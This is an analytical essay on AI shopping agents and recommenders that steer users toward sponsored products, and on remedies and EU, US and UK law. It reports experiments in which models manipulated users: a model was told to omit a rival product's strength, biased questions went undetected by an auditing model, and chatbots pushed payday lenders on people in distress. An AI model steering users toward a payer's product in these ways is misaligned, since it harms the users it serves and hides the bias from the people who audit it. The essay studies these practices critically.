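
Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that users can't see when an agent steers them to a partner, and that each user usually loses too little to sue. The researchers therefore don't want to rely on private lawsuits, and propose that companies report harmful incidents to the US Federal Trade Commission.

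Regulators would face a similar difficulty, because a disloyal recommendation can look reasonable. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, shows how this can happen when the bias is in an assistant's question. Suppose one pair of headphones has better sound, the other is more comfortable, and their batteries are equally good. The assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. Someone who cares mainly about sound may truthfully answer "comfort", just like someone who cares mainly about comfort. Both then get the comfortable pair, which is wrong for the first person, but an auditor who reads the two conversations will find them identical.

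Li tested whether an agent's question can steer a recommendation, using simulated users in 40 cases. One model asked the question, and a separate recommender that was not told which product was sponsored made the choice. After a neutral question, it chose the sponsored product in 40 percent of cases. The figure was the same when the questioning model was told that the platform would benefit from a sale but instructed to remain helpful. It rose to 70 percent when the questioning model was instructed to leave out the rival product's main strength. Another model then reviewed 20 of these conversations. It rated every recommendation as consistent with what the user had said but marked every question as one-sided. Auditors therefore need to examine the questions as well as the recommendations. The experiment doesn't show that any shop steers customers in this way.

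Ordinary quality measures can fail in the same way. In *Sell Me This Stock*, eight models gave investment advice over 23 turns, once with accurate market data and once with manipulated data. Their quality scores were almost identical, but with manipulated data, 65 to 99 percent of the turns contained recommendations that didn't match the user's stated risk tolerance.

A better approach is to compare sessions that differ only in the suspected cause. Liu (2026) did this for travel agencies with simulated travellers and found 7.7 extra recommendations steered by commission per 100 paired sessions with one model and 3.5 with another. Such a figure can show bias in a system even if nobody can tell which travellers it misled. But an outsider can't switch off a real company's commissions, so a regulator would need access to the system or the power to make the company run the test.

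### Sellers that turn agents away

A loyal agent can buy only from sellers that will deal with it. *AI Booking Agents Banned by United Airlines* (Cross, 2026) reports that on 11 November 2026 the airline changed its contract with passengers to ban unauthorised AI agents from booking or changing tickets. Under the new terms, United may cancel any reservation that breaks the rule, so the traveller bears the risk if an agent ignores the ban.

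United says that booking through agents creates security risks and could violate federal rules, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* (2026). Cross adds that passengers can't legally delegate some of the statements they make at check-in to software. That would justify keeping agents away from check-in, but not from booking. The airline's chief executive, Scott Kirby, has also given the commercial reason of avoiding a new intermediary between United and its customers.

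An agent can still serve a traveller who would be best off with United by recommending the flight and letting them book it themselves. If it silently drops the airline from its results, the traveller may pay more elsewhere without knowing why. Authorisation could also create a conflict of interest, because an operator might have to promise an airline favourable treatment in return for access.

Today an agent typically logs in with its user's credentials, so it looks to the seller like the user. Genasci Smith and colleagues want agents to carry verifiable identification that shows whom they act for and what they may do. This would address part of United's security concern but also make agents easier for sellers to recognise and refuse.

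## Whether disclosure and user control protect choice

Few people can check an agent's reasoning or sue over a steered booking. In practice they mostly depend on two simpler protections, which are disclosure of commercial influence and settings that let them change what they see. A disclosure, such as a "Sponsored" label, makes an influence acceptable only if people meet it in a position to act on it:

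- They notice the label.
- They understand that someone paid for what they are seeing.
- They can use this in the decision, which means working out how far to discount the recommendation.
- They have a real alternative.

A disclosure label helps only people who notice it, understand it and know how to respond. For example, if 60 percent of guests notice a label on a hotel site, half of those understand it, and half of those who understand it know what to do about it, the label helps 15 percent of guests, and only if they have somewhere better to look.

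### Whether people notice and understand labels

Affiliate content, which earns its creator a commission on sales, often carries no disclosure. A 2018 study cited in *Nürnberg NLP at ChildSafeAds 2026* (2026) found any disclosure on only about 10 percent of such content on YouTube and Pinterest.

The best-known experiments on labels concern native advertising, meaning paid articles that look like a news site's own. The University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize* describes two by Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans. In the first, 242 people saw a news story and a labelled paid article, and only 17 (7 percent) identified the paid article as advertising. In the second, which tracked participants' eye movements, 17 percent did.

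Ninety percent of people looked at the label when it was in the middle of the page, compared with 60 percent when it was at the bottom and 40 percent when it was at the top, where publishers usually put it. If the three groups were equal in size, about 63 percent of people looked at a label, so at most about a quarter of those who looked recognised the advert. The wording partly explains this, since readers were seven times more likely to recognise an advert labelled "advertising" or "sponsored content" than one labelled "brand voice" or "presented by". But Amazeen and Wojdynski (2017) point out that even "sponsored" is unclear to many people.

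Amazeen reports for Truth in Advertising that in a later study by the same pair, fewer than 10 percent of a representative sample of 800 Americans recognised a labelled article as commercial. Explicit wording in larger, heavier type inside a red box raised recognition, according to Boston University's *Content Confusion in an Era of Fake News*.

These figures probably understate how well people recognise sponsored products in a shop, where they expect sellers to compete for their attention. A chatbot's answer is closer to an article than to a shop. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, about half of the participants noticed no adverts in a chatbot's answers, even with a disclosure on the screen.

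*LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark for adverts in chatbot answers, describes a conflict between placement and labelling. People easily notice an advert at the start of an answer, but it delays the information they want. An advert inside the answer may read smoothly, but a label may make it feel intrusive. Operators would therefore have the strongest reason to omit the label where users are least likely to notice the advert without one.

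*Position* (2026) proposes marking an AI answer as commercially influenced when the sources behind its key claims contain signs of payment, such as affiliate links, but warns that labelling too many answers can backfire. If commercial ties shaped 10 of 100 answers, for example, labelling all 100 would not show users which 10 to check.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

Someone who understands a label still has to decide how much to discount the recommendation. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested how well people do this. Students estimated the value of six jars of coins and earned more for accurate estimates. They saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and got advice from another student who had examined it closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimator's answer was accurate, and others if it was too high. The table shows averages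 from Cain's doctoral dissertation. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict of interest hidden | Conflict of interest disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

When the estimators knew about the conflict, advisers raised their suggestions by $4, but the gap between advice and estimate grew by only about $2.50. The average estimate was then almost exactly right, but individual estimates were further off, probably because some people discounted the advice too much and others too little. The fall in earnings just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

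Cain acknowledges a flaw in the coin experiment. People tended to underestimate how much was in the jars, so inflated advice sometimes pushed them toward the truth. The team's second experiment used the sale prices of houses in Pittsburgh, which participants could judge better, and kept the same pairs together for four rounds. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that estimators again earned less when they knew about the conflict of interest.

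Advisers might exaggerate more after disclosure for two reasons. They may inflate their advice because they expect people to discount it, or they may feel that biased advice is more acceptable once the client has been warned. In a follow-up study, participants judged biased advice to be less unethical if a disclosure came first. However, a smaller group of advisers became more restrained because they thought people would ignore obviously inflated advice.

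Software feels no guilt, so the second reason could apply only to the people who run it. The first could apply to the software too. If labels reduce sales, a system that learns from sales data may come to praise products more warmly because doing so restores sales, even though nobody decided to exaggerate. The label in the ebook experiment didn't eliminate the chatbot's influence, since more than half of that group still chose a sponsored book.

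Another experiment found that disclosure can pressure people to follow advice. Participants chose between two dice games, one of which had prizes worth more than twice as much on average. Some advisers gained if the participant chose the worse game. When these advisers recommended it, 52 percent of participants chose it if they didn't know about the conflict of interest, and 81 percent did if the adviser disclosed it. Participants who were told about the conflict trusted the advice less but felt uncomfortable refusing it, since that would imply that the adviser was corrupt.

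This effect is probably much weaker online, where a shopper can ignore a sponsored product without offending anyone. It shrank when people chose in private, had time to think, or learned of the conflict of interest from someone else.

Researchers disagree about how often disclosure backfires. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that experiments favourable to disclosure often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. The effect of commission on a hotel ranking is rarely so obvious. Customers learn that payment "may affect" the order, but not whether it moved a particular hotel up by one place or by seventy-five.

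### Asking the assistant for a table

Users might do better to change the recommendation than to correct for it afterwards. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test from *Ads in AI Chatbots* in which models chose between a sponsored flight and a much cheaper one. The researchers tested ten models with downloadable weights and two older OpenAI models, and added one of four short requests to the customer's message. The table shows how often the models recommended the sponsored flight.

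| Customer's request | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest acceptable flight and don't discuss sponsorship | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The customer's last request nearly eliminated the effect in eleven of the twelve models, but one small IBM model still recommended the sponsored flight 8 percent of the time. With GPT-4o, the request reduced the rate of sponsored recommendations to zero, a better result than any operator-side measure tested. An operator instruction to act only for the customer reduced the rate from 45 to 26 percent.

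The paper's title overstates the table's effect. The request also tells the model to choose the cheapest acceptable flight, and that rule produced most of the reduction without a table. Nobody tested a table without the rule, which is what someone who cares more about legroom than price would need. The customer's message also included both flights, whereas a real assistant gets its options from the operator. A neutral table is little use if the best flight isn't in it. Asking for the cheapest flight doesn't always work either. Gemini 2.5 Flash still offered wealthy users much more expensive ones.

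Maier and colleagues make an exception for harmful products. When a person in financial trouble asked for help, the two OpenAI models promoted payday lenders in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. The researchers argue that neither better-informed users nor comparison sites would solve this, because someone in distress is in no position to shop around. That is plausible but untested, since they tried their four requests only on flights. Asking a model to list every source of help, including free debt advice, might help.

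The larger difficulty is that people have to know they need to ask for a table. GPT-4o clearly disclosed the sponsorship in only 29 percent of the cases where it mentioned a sponsored flight, and most people in the ebook experiment who talked to a persuasive chatbot reported no bias. Maier and colleagues propose teaching people in schools to ask for tables, which is inexpensive and would presumably help some of them. But if only careful customers ask, an operator can identify them by the request and steer only the others.

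### How many people change the settings

Settings require less attention than labels because, in principle, a person only has to choose once. People say they want this control. In a YouGov poll, 61 percent of EU citizens wanted social media recommendations based on profiling turned off, according to the campaign group People vs Big Tech.

Few people seem to opt out of personalised advertising when they can. *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising* examined an American industry programme that let people opt out of adverts based on their browsing, and found that only 0.23 percent of advert views came from users who had done so. Others may have wanted to opt out but been deterred by the process, which required them to click a small icon on an advert and go through a separate website.

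Other controls are hard to find or to keep. When Chinese apps such as Taobao and Douyin had to offer an off switch for personalised recommendations in March 2022, most put it deep in their menus, according to Pandaily's *Some Chinese Apps Allow Users to Easily Close "Personalize Recommendations"*. Facebook and Instagram returned European users to the profiled feed each time they opened the app, until a Dutch court ordered Meta to stop this in the Netherlands (Fabbri, *Ineffective by design*, 2026). The digital rights network EDRi (2026) complains that YouTube users who switch off the default recommendations get a blank screen. This fails the fourth condition because it leaves them nothing to use instead.

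Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people for *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* and found that few had explored the settings for controlling recommendations. Some didn't know about the settings or couldn't find them, while others expected them to make no difference.

People may use controls more when a service is built around those controls. In the trial described in *Beyond Centralization* (2026), participants changed their settings 248 times and told the system at least 79 times not to recommend something, though people who join such a trial are probably keener on control than most. Participants still clicked more often on the standard personalised ranking than on a more varied one (65.4 versus 62.1 percent).

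Many users also try to steer a system without touching its settings. In interviews for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), people described lingering on posts they wanted more of and refreshing the feed. Twelve participants had stopped using an app or switched to another when its recommendations became repetitive or stopped matching their interests. One man whose feed was full of videos about AI stayed away for a while and found fewer of them when he came back. Low use of settings is therefore weak evidence that people don't care, but these indirect methods are a poor substitute for stating a preference directly, because users have to guess how the algorithm will respond.

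Nobody seems to have good figures on how often people use recommender settings in general. In August 2025 the European Commission was still looking for researchers to find out, and Fabbri leaves open whether people would use better settings.

### What shoppers lose without personal data

Switching off personalisation has drawbacks, which Tianshu Sun and co-authors measured in *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*, an experiment on 555,800 customers of the Chinese marketplace Alibaba. One randomly chosen group got the usual home-page recommendations, and the other got recommendations made without personal data, such as age or past purchases, so the system relied on what was popular.

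The number of different products on the home page fell from 4 million to about 280,000, and the top 1,000 filled 90 percent of the places, according to CKGSB (2024), the business school where Sun now works. Customers clicked on 75 percent fewer of the products they saw and spent 81 percent less through the home page. Small and medium-sized sellers lost 90 percent of these sales, and leading sellers lost 79 percent. Browsing and purchases fell most among women, newcomers to the site and people from smaller cities and towns (USC Marshall, 2023).

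The 81 percent figure covers only the home page. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search*, also tracked how the same customers used the search bar. The customers searched more, and with longer and more specific queries when looking for things they already liked. Extra purchases through search offset 52.8 percent of the loss. Search also brought in far more money than the home page to begin with, and the paper's figures imply that total spending across the two fell by only about 5 percent.

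Some shoppers will have missed a useful product and others will have been spared an impulse purchase, so the lost sales don't measure harm to shoppers. The experiment ran for one ordinary day in summer 2019, so Alibaba had no time to build a better system without personal data, for instance by asking people what they like. The home page also carried no sponsored products. The results are good evidence that personal data help a system match people with products, but they don't show how much of that benefit would remain if the system also used the data to steer shoppers.

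*Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022) describes an experiment in which researchers paid people to turn off personalisation on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, for four weeks. Afterwards, these people used the app less than a control group and reported working or studying more efficiently. A less engaging feed may be a relief to someone who watches more than they want to, but a nuisance to someone shopping for a winter coat.

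An on-off switch can't separate these uses of data. Wu, Liu and colleagues showed participants finer controls, including sliders for how much weight a system gives to demographics, search history or recent behaviour. Similar controls could let a shopper allow a shop to remember their shoe size but not the hours at which they spend carelessly, though the shopper would have more decisions to make. A shop can rank products by commission without personal data, so neither kind of control affects that ranking.

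### Choosing a different recommender

A third remedy is to let people choose who makes their recommendations. An independent recommender would rank the same hotels or products but have no stake in which one the customer picks. Maier and colleagues expect the market to supply something like this. They argue that if chatbots add a markup through sponsored recommendations, comparison services will appear, as Skyscanner and Kayak did for flights, and the markup then can't stay much above the cost of a comparison.

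However, comparison services may also need money from the same sellers, as momondo's paid highlighted spot shows. A recommender's independence from the shop is not enough to protect choice if it still depends on those sellers.

Competition might discourage misleading recommendations. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran their own coin-jar experiment with advisers who had reputations to protect. They concluded that compulsory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. But competition only helps if clients can tell good advice from bad, which is hard for someone who books one big trip a year.

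Using an independent recommender as a second opinion is a smaller step than relying on it entirely. Loewenstein and colleagues found that people gave biased advice less weight when they also had unbiased advice, but only under nearly perfect conditions, in which they knew which adviser was biased, the biased advice was clearly biased, and they received both pieces of advice at once. A browser extension that showed an independent ranking beside the shop's own could meet most of these conditions, but a separate website that people have to remember to visit would not.

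A new recommender also starts without a customer's history, so its suggestions may be as generic as Alibaba's were without personal data. To get more personal suggestions, the customer has to trust another company with their data.

### Which losses of autonomy each remedy can address

The table compares the remedies by the effort they take and by the four accounts of autonomy. "Settings" here means controls over personal data.

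| | Labels | Settings | Independent recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort for the user | Notice and interpret each one | Find the control and sometimes set it again | Choose a service, and perhaps pay or share data |
| Misleading evidence (reasons) | Can correct it | Little help with paid rankings | Can correct it |
| Influence the user would reject (independence) | Reveal it but leave it in place | Remove the part based on personal data | Avoids the platform's, but may add its own |
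| Desires the user wants not to act on (endorsement) | Little help | Can help | Helps if the user sets its goals |
| Too few worthwhile options (options) | No help | Little help | Helps if it searches more widely |

Labels help in case B, where the hotel site hides its commissions, because a label can tell the guest about them. They do little in case C, where the shop waits until the user is tired. A label on an expensive mattress at midnight reaches the user when they are least likely to think about it. A setting works better here because the user can choose it earlier, when they are thinking clearly, and it still applies at midnight.

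Only an independent recommender can do much when a site leaves out a hotel, since labels can only mark hotels that are listed. But it also requires the most effort from people at the start, and if it earns commission, the guest is back in case B with a different company.

All three remedies leave people who do nothing with whatever the platform has chosen for them. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects to off switches for addictive features because they leave people to protect themselves from designs that companies test and profit from. She would prefer these features to be off until someone turns them on. That seems right for endless scrolling. But the same default for all personalisation in shops would take useful recommendations away from people who never open the settings, and newcomers to the site were among those who lost the most in the Alibaba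 experiment.

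## What the law treats as unfair influence

Neither the EU nor the United States has a single legal test for commercial steering. Different rules cover false impressions, harm to consumers and the treatment of rival sellers. The table shows how the main tests would probably apply to case B, the hotel site that ranks by commission without labels, and case C, the shop that shows a user more expensive goods late at night because they buy carelessly then.

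| Law | What it tests | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU unfair-practices law | Distortion of an average consumer's decision, or a practice on a banned list | Unlawful if hotels pay for rank, and probably otherwise | Uncertain |
| EU Digital Services Act | Manipulative interfaces and unexplained recommendations on platforms | Breach if the site doesn't list commission as a main factor | Partial protection on the largest platforms |
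| EU Digital Markets Act | Dominant platforms favouring their own products | Mostly outside | Outside |
| EU AI Act | Manipulation or exploitation that causes significant harm | Probably lawful | Probably lawful |
| US rules on deception | Misleading a reasonable consumer about something important | Probably unlawful | Lawful unless the shop also misleads |
| US rules on unfairness | Substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid | Possibly unlawful | Uncertain |

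### The average consumer

The main EU law is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. Under its general test, a practice is unfair if it falls short of the care expected of an honest trader and is likely to "materially distort" the economic behaviour of the average consumer. A practice does this if it impairs people's ability to make an informed decision so much that they make one they would not otherwise have made.

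Both the directive and the definition of commercial steering compare what people choose with what they would have chosen otherwise, but the directive applies the comparison to an imagined average consumer who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. According to its preamble, the test is not statistical, so even if an experiment showed that a ranking changed 4 percent of bookings, a judge would still have to decide how the average consumer would have reacted. In 2024, in a case about the Italian lender Compass Banca, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair even this consumer's decisions.

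The hotel site in case B would have trouble passing the test. Even careful guests can't allow for a commission they don't know about, and most would presumably want to know. The directive treats leaving out such information as a misleading omission if doing so is likely to change a guest's decision.

The shop in case C can argue that an average consumer reads the price before buying, even at midnight. A court may instead take the viewpoint of a vulnerable group, but the only sources of vulnerability the directive mentions are mental or physical infirmity, age and credulity. The directive also bans aggressive practices, which can include exploiting a misfortune grave enough to impair someone's judgement. That might cover a florist that knowingly sells expensive delivery to the bereaved, but ordinary tiredness is probably not grave enough.

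### Undisclosed payment for rank

The directive also lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, so a regulator doesn't have to show any effect on the average consumer. An amendment that took effect in 2022 added the practice of showing search results without clearly disclosing advertising or payments made specifically for a higher rank. The payment can be a higher commission.

If hotels in case B pay extra commission for a better position, the site breaks this rule. But if their commission rates differ for historical reasons and the site sorts by rate without disclosing it, the site could say that no hotel had paid specifically for its rank.

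A second part of the amendment makes that defence less useful. A site that lets people search different sellers' offers must explain the main factors behind its ranking and their relative importance, in a section that is easy to reach from the results. A site that ranks by commission and doesn't mention this omits information the law treats as material. However, the explanation can be general, and the amendment's preamble exempts firms from revealing in detail how their algorithms work.

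### What platforms must explain and offer

The Digital Services Act of 2022 has three relevant rules for online platforms, which carry other people's offers or content.

Article 25 prohibits interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The wording seems to fit both cases, but the article excludes practices that the 2005 directive or EU data-protection law already covers. The directive covers nearly everything a business does to sell to consumers, so Article 25 gives shoppers little extra protection. It also doesn't apply to a shop that sells only its own stock.

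Article 27 requires platforms to state in their terms and conditions the main factors their recommender systems use and why some matter more than others. If a platform offers several versions of a recommender, users must be able to switch easily between them. The hotel site would have to list commission if it was one of the main factors, though few guests read terms and conditions before booking.

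Article 38 applies only to very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must offer a version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, meaning automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict someone's behaviour. A user in case C who chose this version in the morning would stop the shop from using their record of careless purchases. But the shop could still show everyone more expensive goods at midnight, because that requires no personal data. The ranking in case B doesn't need personal data either, so the option doesn't help the guest.

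### Favouring the platform's own products

The Digital Markets Act bans gatekeepers such as Amazon from favouring their own products in rankings, and a regulator doesn't have to show that consumers were harmed. Amazon could therefore break the rule with a ranking that shoppers like, and Farronato and colleagues estimated that demoting Amazon's brands would leave shoppers slightly worse off.

The hotel site owns no hotels, so it cannot favour its own. The act also requires gatekeepers to rank products on transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions, but this mainly protects sellers. If every hotel can buy a better position on the same published terms, hotels have little reason to complain, but a guest may still get a worse room.

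### The AI Act's harm threshold

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. It also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. A system can be banned for distorting people's behaviour even if nobody intended it to, which avoids the philosophers' dispute over whether software without intentions can manipulate.

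Both bans apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Overpaying 15 euros for a room is hardly significant harm. The act's preamble also states that common advertising practices are not harmful manipulation in themselves if they comply with other laws. It is unsettled whether small losses to a million guests could count as significant harm to a group.

The shop in case C has another defence, because tiredness isn't on the list of vulnerabilities. The result could be different for a gambling site whose system learned to target people deep in debt, because debt is an economic situation and the losses could be ruinous.

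### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act to replace the 2005 directive. It is not yet law, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, may change it. The rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation on promoting fair business-to-consumer commercial practices* (2026) explains that the directive was designed for a market that predated personalisation and the attention economy. The proposed regulation would keep the directive's general test and its list of banned practices, but it would apply directly and replace 27 sets of national rules.

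This change of form makes central enforcement possible. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the Commission can enforce only provisions that apply directly. In large cross-border cases, Article 35(6) would let the Commission fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. For Amazon, the maximum fine would be about $48 billion if sales continued at the latest quarter's rate for a full year.

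Article 10 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would prohibit any trader from running an online interface in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. It resembles Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, but it would also apply to shops that sell their own stock and would have no exception for practices covered by consumer law. According to Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, the proposal's new list of 62 banned practices includes ten dark patterns, such as creating an impression of scarcity or presenting refusal as the wrong choice.

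Two other articles deal with personalisation. Article 12 would ban advertising based on profiling if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor. It would also ban profiling with sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. Article 13 would ban personalised prices that are reasonably likely to cause harm if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable.

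Neither article would stop the shop in case C. The time someone shops isn't sensitive data, and the shop charges everyone the same price for each product. In its impact assessment, the Commission had preferred a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, which would have fitted this case much better. As EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out, that ban is missing from Article 12.

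The requirement of reasonable certainty could also let firms benefit from not looking closely at their own systems. Both articles state that traders don't have to process extra data to find out who is vulnerable. If a system learns to recommend expensive goods to certain people at certain hours, the shop's staff may never know that those people are vulnerable.

A regulator could still use Article 10 to argue that the shop operates its interface in a way that distorts behaviour. The strength of that argument would depend partly on a new definition of vulnerability, which adds any misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make anyone vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal is more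 critical, and stresses that exhaustion or loneliness can change how people respond to commercial pressure. A court that read "gravity" strictly might well decide that a tired shopper doesn't count as vulnerable.

### Agents that are paid to recommend

The proposal's rules on AI agents are stricter about conflicts of interest. They would apply to software that can take legally binding actions for its user, such as entering a contract. An assistant that only suggests a hotel and provides a link would seem to fall outside them. Dolejš reports the law firm Bristows' view that the proposal's rules may cover simple tools that reorder groceries by following fixed instructions.

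When someone first used such an agent, they would have to choose whether to confirm every contract, only some (such as those above a certain price) or none. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an article by the law firm William Fry, describes an exception in Article 26. If the agent's provider receives any payment for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest with the seller, the agent must disclose this and ask for confirmation, even if the user has chosen not to confirm any contracts.

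The rule would require much more than a general notice that commissions may affect recommendations. An agent that books a flight, a hotel and a museum ticket, and earns commission on the first two, would have to stop twice, while an agent funded by subscriptions could book the whole trip without stopping. This would give operators a reason to avoid commissions and show users the information before they are committed.

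Even an agent that earned the same flat fee from every hotel would apparently have to ask for approval each time, and people who see many harmless requests may start to approve them automatically. A confirmation screen for one hotel also doesn't show the traveller which better hotel the agent left out.

### Supporters and critics of the proposal

The Commission estimates that its package could save consumers up to 13.7 billion euros a year, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026). That is about 30 euros per person in the EU, including the value of lost time. The estimate covers the whole package, including subscriptions and video games, so it doesn't show how much people lose through biased recommendations.

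In *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), a collection of expert comments, the law professor Christoph Busch argues that the proposal fills gaps left by the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. He considers the rules on shopping agents especially important, but he is not a detached observer on that point, because the Commission's impact assessment cites his work on agents.

Technology companies argue that new rules are unnecessary. *Digital fairness* (2025), written by the industry association DIGITALEUROPE before the proposal, argues that existing laws already cover manipulative design and false urgency, and that the real need is to enforce them. Apple, Google and TikTok made similar arguments in the public consultation, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*.

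Domínguez de Olazábal agrees that existing law often prohibits deceptive design, but still argues for a list of banned designs. Regulators have had to establish unfairness through complicated legal assessments, and the practices have spread anyway. A list would make these cases simpler. This argument is convincing for fake scarcity messages, which are easy to describe in a list, but less so for rankings, because the same order of hotels can be fair or biased depending on how the site produced it.

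In an industry letter, DIGITALEUROPE (2026) also objects that the Commission's own Regulatory Scrutiny Board found the evidence insufficiently robust. But the Board issued the cited opinion in October 2024 about a review of the existing rules, not about the impact assessment for this proposal.

Other critics think the proposal is too weak. Dachwitz (2026), in *Eine verpasste Chance*, calls it patchwork that leaves people exposed to online tracking and the trade in their data. If so, the shop in case C could keep collecting its record of weak moments. The Commission considered having addictive features, such as endless scrolling, off by default. It rejected this partly because it would disrupt businesses, even though 58 percent of consultation respondents who wanted EU action preferred an opt-in, according to Domínguez de Olazábal.

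In a policy brief published before the proposal, the DSA Observatory (2026) made the more basic criticism that existing EU rules deal with influences on particular choices, when the underlying problem is that providers profit from taking users' time and money. The proposed agent rules partly address this criticism because they apply whenever a provider has a conflict of interest, whether or not the user chose badly. The paragraphs on ordinary rankings, however, still depend largely on showing deception or distortion.

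### Deception and unfairness in the United States

Section 5 of the FTC Act lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) act against deceptive or unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something likely to affect their decision. This standard, which resembles the EU's average-consumer test, can cover omissions and true statements that leave a false impression.

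The agency has already used this rule against a paid ranking. LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products, described its rankings as objective. The FTC alleged that companies could pay for higher positions, and in 2020 the site's operators agreed to pay $350,000 to settle. The hotel site in case B would face a similar legal risk if it presented its list as "best for you". A list with no description would be harder to challenge, because the FTC would have to show that reasonable guests take its order as advice.

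The FTC can find a practice unfair even if it creates no false impression. The agency must show that the practice causes substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid it, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement, a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial. A loss of $4 to each of a million guests might therefore be enough, though it's doubtful that it would be under the AI Act.

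In case C, the main dispute would be whether shoppers could avoid the harm, since they could wait until morning or return the goods. But the 1980 statement addresses sellers who take advantage of obstacles to free decision-making, and the shop chose those hours because the user's judgement was poor. The FTC would also have to show that the more expensive goods were worse value, which won't be true of every purchase.

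The FTC has brought two large cases against Amazon. In the first, the agency said Amazon signed people up for Prime without proper consent and made the subscription hard to cancel. Amazon settled in September 2025 for $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion for refunds, without admitting wrongdoing.

The second is an antitrust case that the FTC and a group of states brought in September 2023. It is much closer to commercial steering, since the complaint alleges that Amazon favours its own products in search results over ones it knows to be better, and replaces relevant results with paid adverts. Amazon denies breaking the law. The judge allowed the FTC's claims to proceed in 2024 and later set the trial for February 2027. But the case is mainly about whether Amazon illegally maintains a monopoly, so a win for the FTC would not necessarily establish that biased recommendations are unlawful for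 a smaller shop.

A federal appeals court has also considered whom a shopping agent acts for. In August 2026, it lifted a preliminary injunction that Amazon had obtained against Comet, an agent made by the AI company Perplexity. According to Legal 500, the court held that under the federal computer-fraud law, the user directing the agent is the one accessing Amazon's systems. The ruling supports people's ability to use an agent they choose, but it doesn't require the agent to be loyal to them. The draft AI AGENT Act would address both choice and loyalty, and PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their Own AI Agents* describes how it would open large platforms to outside agents.

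### A broader idea of vulnerability in Britain

British law still uses the average-consumer test that it shared with the EU, but the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 recognises that people's circumstances can make them vulnerable, and it doesn't require those circumstances to be grave. The user in case C therefore has a better argument than they have under the 2005 directive or would have under the Commission's proposal. The regulator would still have to show that the shop could reasonably have foreseen the vulnerability, which should be easy if the shop chose the hours deliberately. The regulator can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover.

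### Influence that the tests miss

The hardest influence to reach under these laws is true, has an undisclosed weight in the ranking and differs from user to user.

Under the 2005 directive, a factually correct statement can still mislead through its overall presentation, but someone has to identify the false impression. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, ebook chatbots added caveats to every book except the sponsored one, and each caveat could have been accurate. A reader would then have been misled only about how the books compared, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

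A site can disclose that commission affects its rankings without revealing how much, and the weight it gives commission can change which hotel comes first. In the earlier example, hotel A ranks first if the site gives its margin a weight of 0.1, and hotel B ranks first if the weight is 0.5. In both cases, the site could truthfully publish that value to guests matters more than commission, and the guest would have no way to know which ranking they were seeing.

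Differences between users make a general explanation even less useful. A site might ignore commission when ranking results for people who compare prices, but weight it heavily for those who don't. A published statement that commission "may" affect results would be true for both groups. The average-consumer test also fits this practice badly, because the court imagines a careful consumer and the site never uses the practice on such people. A regulator could ask the court to consider the average member of the targeted group instead. The vulnerability rules, however, would apply only if people who rarely compare prices qualified as vulnerable.

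### The problem of proof

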